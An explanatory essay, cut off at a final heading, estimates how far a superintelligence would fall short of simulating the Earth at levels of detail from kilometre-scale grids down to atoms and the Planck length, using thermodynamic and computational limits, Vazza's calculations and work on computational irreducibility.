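# The gap between superintelligence and the ability to simulate the whole Earth, and how fast it might close

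## What it would mean to simulate the planet

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the best-known statement of the idea that a great enough mind could compute the whole world, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902). He imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and is vast enough to analyze it all. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as plain as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

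Simulating the planet has become a practical question because many of the largest AI developers want to build systems that think as well as people do, and then better. A *superintelligence* is an AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. A *planet simulation* is a computation that reproduces how the Earth, including its people, changes over time at a stated level of detail. A superintelligence could still be short of the computing power and measurements it would need to run a planet simulation. *The gap* is the size of that shortfall.

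Laplace made it easy to assume that a great enough intelligence could predict the whole world. He called his imagined predictor an intelligence and placed people lower on the same scale, writing that astronomy offers "a feeble idea" of it. One of his examples was Halley's comet. Edmond Halley recognised the comet of 1682 as the one seen in 1531 and 1607, and predicted that it would return around the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and put its closest approach to the Sun in early April. On this view, if people can do this for a comet, a better mind should be able to do it for a storm, and a still better one for an election. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, see this picture as the basis of the common assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. In a world as regular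 as Laplace's, enough intelligence should be able to exploit the regularity anywhere.

A comet is a misleadingly easy case, because Clairaut's calculation, which Laplace called immense, involved only the comet, the Sun and two planets. Laplace thought the human mind would always stay "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he imagined. Two pages later he says that a molecule of air follows a path as fixed as any planet's, and that the only difference is our ignorance. His book is about probability, the tool for coping with that ignorance, which is why Neil Lawrence, in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), calls the demon a straw man. Lawrence breaks the demon's feat into three ingredients: laws, data and computing.

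*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) defines the same ingredients exactly. The state of the world now is x₀, and φₜ is the rule that carries any state forward by a time t, so the later state is φₜ(x₀). The demon knows the true x₀ and φₜ, and can compute φₜ(x₀) arbitrarily fast. Computing power provides only the speed. To test how far that alone goes, the paper imagines a forecaster with unlimited computing power who predicts the fish population of a pond. His rule for next week's population is never off by more than half a percent of what the pond can hold. In the paper's worked example, his probabilities for the population after eight weeks barely overlap with the correct ones.

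Intelligence helps most directly with the rule, since finding laws is what good scientists do. It can also improve computers and instruments, but somebody still has to build them and take the measurements.

### Two senses of superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ..." (quoted in Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*). Such an intellect might think faster than people, pool many smaller minds, or think better.

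Sotala restates the ability as learning, from small amounts of sense data, which actions best further one's goals, and compares it with what people can do. He retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein that shows how little an expert may need to work out. A fire lieutenant's crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was hotter than it should have been, and the fire was strangely quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without being able to say why. After they left, the floor collapsed, because the fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He had no model of the house to run and acted only on a few signs that the fire wasn't behaving as he expected.

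*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, sets a much higher standard. Its superintelligence reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it finishes perhaps ten times sooner. But this standard still compares AI with people, and since no group of that size could simulate the planet person by person or atom by atom, an AI could meet it without doing so either.

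Heninger and Johnson use "superintelligence" in a stronger sense, to mean a mind with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or as much computing power and memory as one likes, limited only by the laws of physics. They choose this sense because any limit on such a mind is also a limit on everything weaker. Their main example is chaos, the exponential growth of small errors. But a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense can also be limited by a shortage of chips or electricity. Computing is half of the problem, and the stronger sense assumes an unlimited supply of it, so questions about the gap need Bostrom's sense, which the rest of this discussion uses.

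Even the most intelligent agent possible in theory would fall short of Laplace's intelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe an agent called AIXI, which considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and plans using the weighted result. No agent can score higher on the measure of general intelligence they use, but AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it. Unlike Laplace's intelligence, which never has to guess, AIXI also starts out ignorant and has to observe the world to learn which hypotheses are right.

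None of this puts a low limit on what AI can do. Sotala argues that the existence of limits to prediction does not mean people are anywhere near them. Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", but they admit that their list of fundamental limits does not settle whether it could simulate, for example, a full human brain.

### Three aims and three levels of detail

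How much computing power a simulation needs depends on its purpose. A *predictive* simulation has to predict what the actual Earth will do, as a weather forecast does. A *plausible* simulation has to produce an Earth-like history that could have happened, but it need not match the real one. A *convincing* simulation only has to seem real to the minds inside it, so it can leave out anything they wouldn't notice.

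Only a predictive simulation has to start from the Earth's true initial state, x₀. A plausible simulation can start from any state the Earth might have been in, which removes much of the need for measurements. It may still need a very large computer.

The aim of convincing a simulation's inhabitants comes from Bostrom (2001). In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, he argues that a far more advanced civilisation could run simulations of its own ancestors. The computing power needed depends on the simulation's "scope and granularity", and he considers simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level infeasible without radically new physics. But the simulators can save computing power by leaving out the fine structure of the Earth's interior, storing distant stars in highly compressed form, and filling in what an electron microscope shows when somebody looks into it. If an inhabitant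 notices a flaw, the simulators can edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. Editing memories and rerunning scenes would not help a forecaster who wants to know what the real Earth will do.

*Level of detail* means the smallest thing that the simulation tracks. Take a wet morning in one town:

- With kilometre-wide cells of air and sea, the simulation has one rainfall figure for a whole neighbourhood.
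- With individual minds, it has the commuter who looks out of the window and decides to work from home.
- With atoms, it has every atom of every raindrop on the glass.

Simulation at the kilometre level already exists. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) ran a model of the atmosphere, oceans, land, vegetation and carbon cycle on a grid with 1.25 km spacing. The grid has about 50 billion cells, with roughly twenty numbers for each. A cell over a big city may contain tens of thousands of people, and the model tracks none of them. It can represent anything smaller than a cell only as an average or a rule of thumb. Older climate models, with much wider cells, represent whole storm systems this way. Every Earth model in use is a *coarse model*, meaning that it tracks averages or summaries instead of the smaller parts they describe.

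There are fewer people on Earth than cells in that grid, but each mind would take much more computation to simulate. The arithmetic for a cell is fairly simple, whereas even the lowest estimate Bostrom cites for a brain is 10^14 operations a second.

Aims and levels of detail can be combined in any way. The same kilometre-scale model can produce a predictive simulation of next week's weather or a plausible one of storms over decades in a warmer climate. A convincing simulation models minds in detail and the rest of the world roughly. Whether a superintelligence could simulate the Earth therefore depends on the simulation's purpose and level of detail.

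### Orders of magnitude and time compression

Quantities in this subject differ so much that people compare them in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. Three orders of magnitude is a thousandfold difference, and six is a millionfold. The Earth is about seven orders of magnitude wider than a person is tall. When the gap is twenty orders of magnitude, an error of a factor of two hardly matters.

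*Time compression* measures a simulation's speed. It is the simulated time divided by the time the computer takes, so 1 means real time. Klocke and colleagues reached 145.7, so a simulated year took about two and a half days and a century would take a little over eight months. They put the useful range for climate science between a few tens and a few hundreds. Studies of change over centuries become practical only at about 3,000.

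A predictive simulation has to run much faster than real time, or its forecast arrives after the event. The other two aims have no minimum speed. Minds inside a slow simulation would slow down with everything else and would have no way to notice.

Simulations run much more slowly on finer grids. To compare models with different grids, Klocke and colleagues assume that time compression on a given machine varies with the cube of the cell width, so cells a tenth as wide would make a simulation run a thousand times slower. If the computer that reached 145.7 had enough memory for such a grid, the cells would still be over a hundred metres across, but time compression would fall to about 0.15 and a forecast for tomorrow would take about a week.

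### The argument in four steps

The case for a wide gap has no single founding text. Put together from its parts, it runs like this:

1. To outperform people, an AI has to choose better than they do, across nearly every field, from the evidence it can get. People do not simulate the planet in order to choose, so beating them does not require it.
2. To simulate the planet, a computer has to store and update the state of everything at the chosen level of detail. If the aim is predictive, it also needs a measured starting state, and it has to run faster than real time.
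3. At the level of minds, and far more so at the level of atoms, the second requirement exceeds the first by many orders of magnitude. A superintelligence could therefore exist while the gap was still wide.
4. The time the gap takes to close is its size divided by the rate of growth. If G is the gap in orders of magnitude of computing power, and r is the number of orders gained each year, the time in years is T = G / r.

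Whether step 3 is true depends on the level of detail. At the kilometre level, it is false for a model without people, because Klocke and colleagues ran one far faster than real time without a superintelligence's help.

Step 4 divides by r, which is easy to get wrong. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power behind AI grows about tenfold a year, or one order of magnitude. They multiply 1.5 for better hardware by 2.5 for more spending and 3 for better algorithms, and round down. At that rate, a gap of ten orders closes in ten years. But the factor for algorithms reflects how much less computing it takes to train an AI model to a given standard, and this saving does not carry over to simulating air or atoms. Without that factor, growth is a little under fourfold a year, and the same gap takes about seventeen years to close. The formula also covers only computing power.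 Thermometers, satellites and brain scanners do not multiply as fast as chips, so a predictive simulation may still lack the measurements it needs when the computers are ready.

There are two main objections. The first is that a coarse model may be enough. A planner who wants to know what a drought will do to grain prices may need only averages over farms and buyers, without simulating minds or atoms. The second is that growth may be explosive. If AI systems speed up the research that improves AI systems, the growth rate r rises from year to year, and dividing by today's rate greatly overestimates the wait.

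## What physics says a full simulation would cost

A superintelligence might design much better computers than people can, but those computers would still have to obey thermodynamics and quantum mechanics. Physicists have used these laws to work out how much information a region of space can hold, how much energy it takes to erase a bit, and how fast any machine can compute. We can use these limits to quantify the claim that simulating the planet is far harder than outthinking people, at least for a simulation that tracks every atom or something smaller.

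### Limits on memory and energy

A bit records a choice between two possibilities, so a system with N distinguishable states can hold log₂ N bits. Entropy also measures the number of states on a logarithmic scale, so the most information a system can hold is its maximum entropy, converted into bits.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found an upper limit on this amount, now known as the *Bekenstein bound*:

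I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

I is the information in bits, E is the total energy of the object, including the energy equivalent of its mass, and R is the radius of the smallest sphere that fits around it. ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. The bound comes from a thought experiment about black holes. If a box could hold more entropy than this, dropping it into a black hole could lower the total entropy of the universe, which would break the second law of thermodynamics.

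A running simulation also has to overwrite its memory, and that takes energy. The *Landauer limit*, after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, is the least energy needed to erase one bit:

ΔE ≥ kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature at which the computer gives off heat. The limit exists, as Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), because the laws of motion never merge two different states into one. When a computer resets a bit that could have been 0 or 1, the information about which it was must go either into another part of the memory or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Bérut and colleagues verified the principle by experiment in 2012. Today's processors use far more than the minimum, as *The Shared Prosperity Internet* (2026) points out.

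### Vazza's three cases

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), Franco Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, combined the two formulas to examine whether our world could be a simulation. He multiplied the most bits an object could hold by the least energy per bit. He assumed a computer that gives off its heat at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the faint microwave radiation that fills space. The minimum energy per bit is then about a hundred times lower than at room temperature.

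His first case is the whole visible universe. It could hold up to 3.5 × 10^124 bits, and encoding them would take about thirty orders of magnitude more energy than the universe contains.

The second case is the Earth alone, at what he calls full resolution. That means down to the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres, which is twenty orders of magnitude smaller than a proton. The calculation has three steps:

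1. The Earth's mass, about 6 × 10^24 kilograms, is equivalent to about 5.4 × 10^41 joules.
2. With that energy and a radius of 6,370 kilometres, the Bekenstein bound comes to 9.8 × 10^74 bits.
3. At 2.6 × 10^-23 joules a bit, setting them up takes 2.55 × 10^52 joules, or 2.55 × 10^59 erg in the units Vazza uses.

This is nearly half the energy in the mass of Palomar 2, a globular cluster (a dense ball of old stars) with the mass of 330,000 Suns, and almost fifty billion times the energy in the mass of the Earth. It is only enough for the starting state. Vazza estimates that the computer would need roughly the same amount again for every time step, so after about a million steps the total would match the mass-energy of the Milky Way. If a step is the time light takes to cross a Planck length, a million steps would cover about 5 × 10^-38 seconds.

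Memory is just as far out of reach. Vazza cites Anders Sandberg's 1999 estimate that a realistic computer the size of Jupiter could store about 10^47 bits. A full simulation would need 28 orders of magnitude more.

The third case is a "low-resolution" Earth, which Vazza requires not to contradict any experiment that people have done. Particles of higher energy probe shorter distances (λ = hc/E), so the most energetic particles ever detected determine how fine the simulation has to be. The Large Hadron Collider probes very short distances, but only inside its 27-kilometre ring, and cosmic rays probe shorter ones, but only in the atmosphere. The simulation could therefore be coarser in the rest of the planet if it weren't for neutrinos, which pass right through the Earth. The most energetic neutrino detected so far had about 10^17 electronvolts, which corresponds to a length of 1.2 × 10^-21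 centimetres, about thirteen orders of magnitude smaller than an atom.

Vazza scales the number of bits down by the ratio of the Planck length squared to the neutrino length squared and gets 1.65 × 10^51. Setting up these bits takes 4.3 × 10^35 erg, which the Sun gives off in about two minutes. A black hole with a radius of about a millionth of a millimetre could store them.

The speed required rules out this simulation. Tracking the neutrinos requires time steps of 4.1 × 10^-32 seconds, so each simulated second takes more than 10^31 operations on every bit. Vazza considers using a black hole, the densest computer that physics allows, which could perform between 8 × 10^15 and 5.6 × 10^17 operations per bit per second, depending on its temperature. One simulated second would then take between 1.3 million and about 100 million years. (The paper gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but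 the 4.2 × 10^13 seconds it is based on equal 1.3 million years.) Running the simulation in real time would require at least 10^66 watts by Vazza's estimate, equivalent to converting about 6 × 10^18 Suns entirely into energy every second.

### How much the Earth really holds

The Bekenstein bound gives the most information that anything with the Earth's size and mass could hold, but real matter holds far less. For one kilogram in a litre, the bound is about 10^42 bits. Lloyd calculated the maximum entropy of that kilogram directly, assuming all its mass had turned into radiation at nearly 600 million degrees, and got 2 × 10^31 bits. An ordinary kilogram that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus would hold only about 10^25 bits. The Earth's bound of 9.8 × 10^74 bits is likewise far more than the real Earth holds.

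The number of updates is also too high. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to at most 2E/πħ distinguishable states a second. For the Earth, with its whole mass counted as energy, the limit is about 3 × 10^75 changes a second. Vazza's low-resolution simulation makes about 4 × 10^82 bit updates for every simulated second, more than ten million times the number of changes the Earth itself can make in a second.

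At full resolution the mismatch is far larger. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) calculates that the entire universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations so far. Updating every bit of the full-resolution Earth at each Planck-length step would take that many operations in less than a minute of simulated time. The real Earth gets through a minute within that limit, so most of those updates can't correspond to anything that happens.

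Vazza himself tries a longer time step of 10^-20 seconds, about the shortest interval measured in a laboratory. At the speeds he gives for the black hole, a simulated second then takes minutes or hours instead of millions of years, so the third case depends heavily on the neutrinos. He also grants that describing how a system evolves may take fewer bits than the bound allows. In earlier work he statistically encoded the large-scale pattern of the universe's galaxies in about 4 × 10^16 bits, which is 108 orders of magnitude below his figure for the universe. But he thinks it implausible that an error-free simulation across all scales could use even several orders of magnitude fewer bits than he estimates. He may be right about a simulation that has to be correct down to the Planck length, but his claim is much less convincing for one that only has to get atoms right.

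Other critics object to his choice of what to simulate. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on his paper in the same journal, *Frontiers in Physics*, and explained their objection in an essay, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. They call Vazza's three conclusions "likely correct", but only for a simulation that computes all the physics everywhere, all the time. Bostrom's argument needs only a convincing simulation, with detail filled in on demand. Bostrom (2025) makes the same objection in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, writing that critiques like Vazza's "miss the point".

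Vazza anticipated this in his paper's conclusions, where he argues that people who share a consistent world need a consistent model of it, and that once they start doing physics experiments, the model soon grows into a planet simulated down to very small scales. Edge and Brown reply that he asserts this growth without showing it. In April 2026 Vazza answered on Mastodon, "I stand by my take." He added that he had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test, and that he couldn't see how to test a version in which only one mind is real.

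The dispute is about convincing simulations, and whether producing detail on demand would take little computation depends mostly on what it takes to simulate minds. Requiring neutrinos makes little sense for a predictive simulation. They pass through the planet almost without interacting with anything, so leaving them out would not make a forecast of storms or harvests any worse.

### Counting atoms

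A less demanding estimate starts from the number of atoms. At Lloyd's figure of about 10^25 nuclei per kilogram, the Earth has roughly 10^50 atoms. If each takes about ten bits to describe, the total is 10^51 bits, which happens to be close to the size of Vazza's low-resolution Earth. Ten bits is a reasonable round number, since the entropy of iron at room temperature is about five bits per atom and the Earth's interior is much hotter.

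The big saving is in the time step. The fastest vibrations of atoms in molecules take around ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds), so a simulation can follow them in steps of one femtosecond. This is more than sixteen orders of magnitude longer than Vazza's step. If the computer erases and rewrites every bit at every step, at room temperature and exactly at the Landauer limit, the cost of running in real time is:

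10^50 atoms × 10 bits × 10^15 steps a second = 10^66 erasures a second

10^66 erasures a second × 3 × 10^-21 joules = 3 × 10^45 watts

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so the simulation would need the power output of about 8 × 10^18 Suns. The Milky Way has a few hundred billion stars. Even if all of them were as bright as the Sun, the simulation would need tens of millions of such galaxies to power it.

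The estimate is also probably several orders of magnitude too low for a conventional program. Programs that simulate atoms usually store each atom's position and velocity to many decimal places, which takes hundreds of bits. They also have to calculate the forces between neighbouring atoms at every step, and an ordinary computer produces and discards many intermediate results when it does this.

A plausible or convincing simulation has no minimum speed, so running it slowly would reduce the power it needs. But each simulated second would still take 3 × 10^45 joules in total. The Sun would need about 250 billion years to supply this much energy, and it will shine for only about ten billion, so its entire lifetime output would be enough for about a twenty-fifth of a simulated second.

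### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd's paper seems to give a very different answer. He calculates the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer, which he calls the "ultimate laptop". The speed limit is again 2E/πħ, and a kilogram has an energy of mc², or about 9 × 10^16 joules, so the computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Splitting the work among more processors doesn't change the total, because each processor then has less energy and runs proportionally slower.

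At that speed, the atom-level simulation's 10^66 updates a second would require about 2 × 10^15 kilograms of ultimate laptops, roughly the mass of an asteroid ten kilometres wide. Storing 10^51 bits would take more, about 5 × 10^19 kilograms, which is still less than a hundred-thousandth of the Earth's mass and much less than the Moon's. The other calculation, by contrast, requires more power than millions of galaxies emit as light.

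The two limits differ because Lloyd's depends on the energy a computer contains, and Landauer's on the energy it gives off as heat. A computer that never erased anything could in principle keep reusing the same energy. Lloyd compares this to borrowing energy from a battery, using it for an operation and then returning it.

In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation with reversible steps, which lose no information. Ordinary logic operations often destroy information. AND, for example, takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1, so a result of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. The Toffoli gate avoids this loss. It takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and the inputs are still there. Lloyd notes that engineers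 have built electronic circuits on this reversible principle, and that they give off considerably less heat.

An atom-level simulation suits this kind of computer unusually well because the fundamental laws of motion for atoms are reversible. In principle, a program can follow them without discarding information.

In a footnote, Vazza accepts that reversible computing is possible but says that operations such as AND and the correction of errors make some erasure unavoidable. Bennett's result contradicts him on AND. In *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation* (2025), Lincoln Cannon objects that reversible computing may also greatly reduce the energy needed to correct errors. Cannon admits that he isn't an expert in the physics, and he gives no figures, but Lloyd's paper contains enough information to calculate some.

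An error is information that the computer doesn't want, and to get rid of it the computer has to pay the Landauer limit. If a fraction ε of the operations go wrong, and correcting each error means erasing one bit, the power needed is

P = ε × 10^66 × kT ln 2

In other words, reversible computing cuts the original 3 × 10^45 watts by a factor of ε.

| How the computer works | Power needed | Compared with the Sun |
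|---|---|---|
| Erases every bit at every step, at room temperature | 3 × 10^45 watts | 8 × 10^18 Suns |
| The same, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero | 2.6 × 10^43 watts | 7 × 10^16 Suns |
| Reversible, one error in 10^10 operations, at room temperature | 3 × 10^35 watts | 8 × 10^8 Suns |
| Reversible, one error in 10^19 operations, at room temperature | 3 × 10^26 watts | 0.8 of a Sun |

A reversible computer could simulate the Earth atom by atom in real time on the light of one star, provided it made no more than about one error in 10^19 operations. Physics doesn't rule this out, but a machine with 10^51 bits would have to work almost perfectly.

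The ultimate laptop is a poor candidate for running the simulation. It works at nearly 600 million degrees, and Lloyd writes that its memory looks like a thermonuclear explosion. Removing an error at that temperature takes about two million times as much energy as at room temperature. He calculates that the laptop would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in 10^10 operations. Even then, removing the errors from a one-kilogram laptop would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun produces. The simulation needs 2 × 10^15 kilograms, which would take the output of about 2 × 10^15 Suns. Accounting for errors therefore brings Lloyd's picture much closer to Landauer's.

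Lloyd also considers a computer made of ordinary matter, with one bit on each nucleus and about 10^15 operations per bit per second. A kilogram of it performs around 10^40 operations a second. Simulating the Earth atom by atom would then take about 10^26 kilograms, both for speed and for memory. This is roughly the mass of Neptune, or seventeen Earths. The computer is heavier than the planet because it uses ten atoms to describe each one. Moving data in and out would also be slow. Lloyd estimates that a far smaller machine, with only 10^23 bits, would take about 10,000 years to read and rewrite its memory once through a single channel at 10^12 bits a second.

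Keeping errors in memory instead of erasing them doesn't solve the problem either. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) shows that, once error correction is included, the memory a computation needs grows in proportion to the number of operations, so a long simulation would fill its computer's memory with old errors.

On any of these estimates, the gap is very wide for an atom-level simulation. Even with the Sun's entire output, a superintelligence using ordinary, irreversible logic would have almost nineteen orders of magnitude too little power. With near-perfect reversible logic the power might suffice, but it would still have to build a computer with the mass of a giant planet. It would not need that much power or mass to outthink every human, since human brains weigh only about 1.4 kilograms each.

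### What quantum effects add

Ten bits per atom assumes that each atom has its own state. In quantum mechanics, particles can be *entangled*, so that a list of their separate states doesn't fully describe them together. An exact description of n entangled particles with two states each generally takes 2^n numbers on a conventional computer. For 300 particles this is about 2 × 10^90 numbers, more than the around 10^80 atoms in the visible universe. Storing the state this way would therefore make an exact quantum simulation of even a speck of dust infeasible on a conventional computer, however efficient its chips were.

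Some real materials do seem to be this hard to simulate. Ringel and Kovrizhin showed in 2017 that simulating one effect in a quantum Hall system, in which electrons move through a thin layer in a strong magnetic field, would be exponentially difficult. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) takes this as possible evidence against a classical simulation of our universe. Bostrom answers that Ringel and Kovrizhin focused on one family of methods, quantum Monte Carlo, and that the simulators could use quantum computers anyway.

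A quantum computer stores entanglement directly, because its own particles are entangled, so the number of quantum bits it needs grows only in proportion to the size of the simulated system. That removes the exponential growth in storage, but the other limits remain. Lloyd's speed limit already applies to quantum computers, and Vazza points out that they can't exceed the Bekenstein bound either. At best, a quantum computer brings the resources needed for an exact simulation back down towards the planet-sized machine. Most of the Earth probably doesn't need an exact quantum description, and how far approximations can go depends on algorithms.

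### Coarser levels

These limits matter much less for simulations that leave out atoms. The kilometre-scale Earth model that Klocke and colleagues ran tracks about 10^12 numbers, or about 6 × 10^13 bits at 64 bits per number. Erasing all of those bits at the Landauer limit would take about 2 × 10^-7 joules, less than a mosquito uses to fly for a second. Supercomputers use megawatts to run such models because today's chips use far more energy than the limit requires. Engineering and money limit weather and climate simulations at this level of detail long before fundamental physics does.

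The physical limits also leave ample room for simulating every human mind. At Bostrom's low figure of 10^14 operations a second per brain, eight billion brains would need 8 × 10^23 operations a second. If each operation erased a single bit, the Landauer limit would put the minimum power at about 2,300 watts, roughly what an electric kettle uses. Other estimates for a brain are much higher, and a real operation erases many bits, but the power could rise by more than twenty orders of magnitude before it reached the output of the Sun.

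Simulating a person's molecules takes much more computation than simulating their thoughts. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* puts the biochemical information processing in a single human body at the same order of magnitude as that of all the electronic computers on Earth. Whether the gap is wide for a simulation of people therefore depends on how much of that chemistry the simulation has to include.

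## Whether better algorithms could avoid the full cost

The atom-level estimates assume that the computer calculates what every atom does at every moment. Clever methods can sometimes avoid this. If a planet orbited its star with nothing else nearby, an astronomer could find its position a million years from now by solving one short equation, without tracing the orbits in between. A superintelligence would probably be very good at finding such shortcuts, but some systems may not have any.

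### Systems without shortcuts

In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many systems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to learn their state after a million steps is to work through all million. He thought that irreducible systems in nature were the main reason people find complex things so hard to model.

Stephen Wolfram studied *cellular automata*, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives a 0 or a 1 for each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. One of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can, given the right starting row. This makes it irreducible, because a general shortcut for rule 110 would also be a shortcut for every other computation, and some computations provably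 have none.

The Earth contains billions of computers, and some of their programs have no shortcut, so an exact simulation of the Earth would have to run those programs too. Nobody has proved that the Earth as a whole is irreducible.

### Predicting the summary instead

People rarely want the exact state of anything, though. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for coarse models of all 256 rules. A coarse model passes their test if

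C(fᵀ(a)) = g(C(a))

Here a is the row of cells, and fᵀ means T steps of the original rule. C is a summary that replaces each block of cells with one symbol, and g is one step of a new, coarser rule. Running the original rule and then summarising has to give the same result as summarising first and then running the coarse rule.

Rule 146 is a good example, because it produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if one neighbour is 1 and the other two cells are 0. Otherwise it becomes 0. For the summary, Israeli and Goldenfeld cut the row into blocks of three and wrote 1 for a block of three 1s and 0 for any other block. Here is a row of fifteen cells, with nothing but 0s on either side:

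| Step | Rule 146 | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 010 111 111 111 001 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 100 011 111 110 110 | |
| 2 | 010 101 111 100 000 | |
| 3 | 000 000 111 010 000 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

The summary follows rule 128, a much simpler rule in which a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. One step of rule 128 covers three steps of rule 146. This works because three cells in a row can all become 1 under rule 146 only if they and the cell on each side were all 1 a step earlier. So for a block to be all 1s after three steps, all nine cells in that block and its two neighbouring blocks must have been 1 at the start.

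Rule 128 also has a shortcut. A run of k ones loses one from each end at every step, so k − 2t are left after t steps. A run of 1,000 full blocks therefore disappears after 500 coarse steps, or 1,500 steps of rule 146, and nobody has to run either rule to find this out. However, the summary leaves out all the small patterns, which are the complicated part. Changing a 010 to a 000 may alter the small patterns over a wider and wider area as time goes on, but it does not change the summary.

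Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse models for 240 of the 256 rules. They found none for the other 16, and don't know whether more computing power would have helped. Their result is also weaker evidence about systems that are certainly irreducible. Only rule 110 had been proved irreducible; rule 146 had not. The simplest coarse model they found for rule 110 records whether a block of five cells is 01010. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so the model records its absence at every step after the start.

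They gave a better example, an automaton with two layers, one that follows rule 110 and one that follows rule 128. The automaton as a whole is irreducible, but the second layer is easy to predict. Similarly, one can predict when a laptop on a train will reach the next station without knowing what it is computing.

Finding a good summary is hard. Israeli and Goldenfeld had to pick a block size and a way of sorting the blocks, test the combination, and try another if it failed. There are 256 ways to sort blocks of three cells into 0s and 1s, more than four billion for blocks of five, and about 2 × 10^19 for blocks of six. A superintelligence could probably search these possibilities far better than people can, and this may be the most useful thing it could do to narrow the gap. AI weather models are already coarse models of this kind, learned from records of past weather.

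Physics depends on good summaries too. *Prediction* (2010) points out that every molecule of air in an office follows a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The room's temperature and pressure, which summarize the motion of all those molecules, still obey simple laws.

The weather is a harder case. *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) reports an objection from the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who argues that a simulation can't generally ignore what happens at short distances and still get long distances right. In the weather, small disturbances affect large ones. She thinks climate scientists get their rules of thumb for anything smaller than a cell about right only because they can check them against observations. If so, a superintelligence would need good measurements as well as good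 ideas to find good coarse models. The models would be hardest to check in a plausible simulation of an Earth very unlike the real one, because there would be nothing to compare them with.

### Known equations that nobody can solve exactly

Matter can be hard to simulate even when we know the laws it follows. Physicists often want to know a material's *band gap*, a range of energies that its electrons can't have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs, and transistors depend on it. In principle, physicists can calculate it from the Schrödinger equation, which they have known since 1926.

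But the electrons are entangled, so the size of an exact description again grows exponentially with their number. If a computer divides space into K points in each of three directions, the joint state of N electrons takes K^(3N) numbers to describe. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the repeating unit of table salt, together have 28 electrons. With only ten points in each direction, their state takes 10^84 numbers, far more than any computer on Earth could store.

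Physicists therefore solve easier equations. The most popular method, *density functional theory*, replaces the joint state with the density of electrons at each point. On the same grid, that takes 1,000 numbers instead of 10^84. But nobody knows the exact term this method needs for how the electrons affect each other, so physicists approximate it. The simplest approximation, LDA, treats the electrons around each point as if their density were uniform. It is fast, but often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. Another method, GW, is much more accurate but much slower.

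The time LDA takes grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, and for GW it grows with the fourth power. Suppose that a computer with 128 processor cores needs one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 electrons, and that the two methods differ only in how they scale:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

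Even the slower method isn't exact. When Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev tested a full version of GW in 2006, it was very accurate for some materials but about 8 percent off for diamond, one of the simplest crystals.

A simulation would split the Earth into many smaller calculations, since electrons that are far apart barely affect each other. But at ten atoms a minute, about what the LDA figure implies, one such computer would still need 10^49 minutes to process the Earth's 10^50 atoms. This covers a single instant, and an atom-level simulation needs about 10^15 instants for each simulated second.

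AI can greatly reduce the computation needed. Researchers already train models on calculations for small systems and apply them to much larger pieces of material, though the models reproduce the errors in those calculations. A superintelligence would probably find better approximations than LDA and GW. Whether any method can be both fast and accurate for every material is an open mathematical question, and if none can, a superintelligence couldn't create one.

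Better algorithms also can't reduce the number of atoms. Even if they compressed each atom's state as far as its entropy allows, to about five bits for iron, an exact record of the Earth would still take half the memory estimated earlier. An algorithm that needs less memory has to discard some detail, which makes it a coarse model.

### The hardness assumptions that fell in 2026

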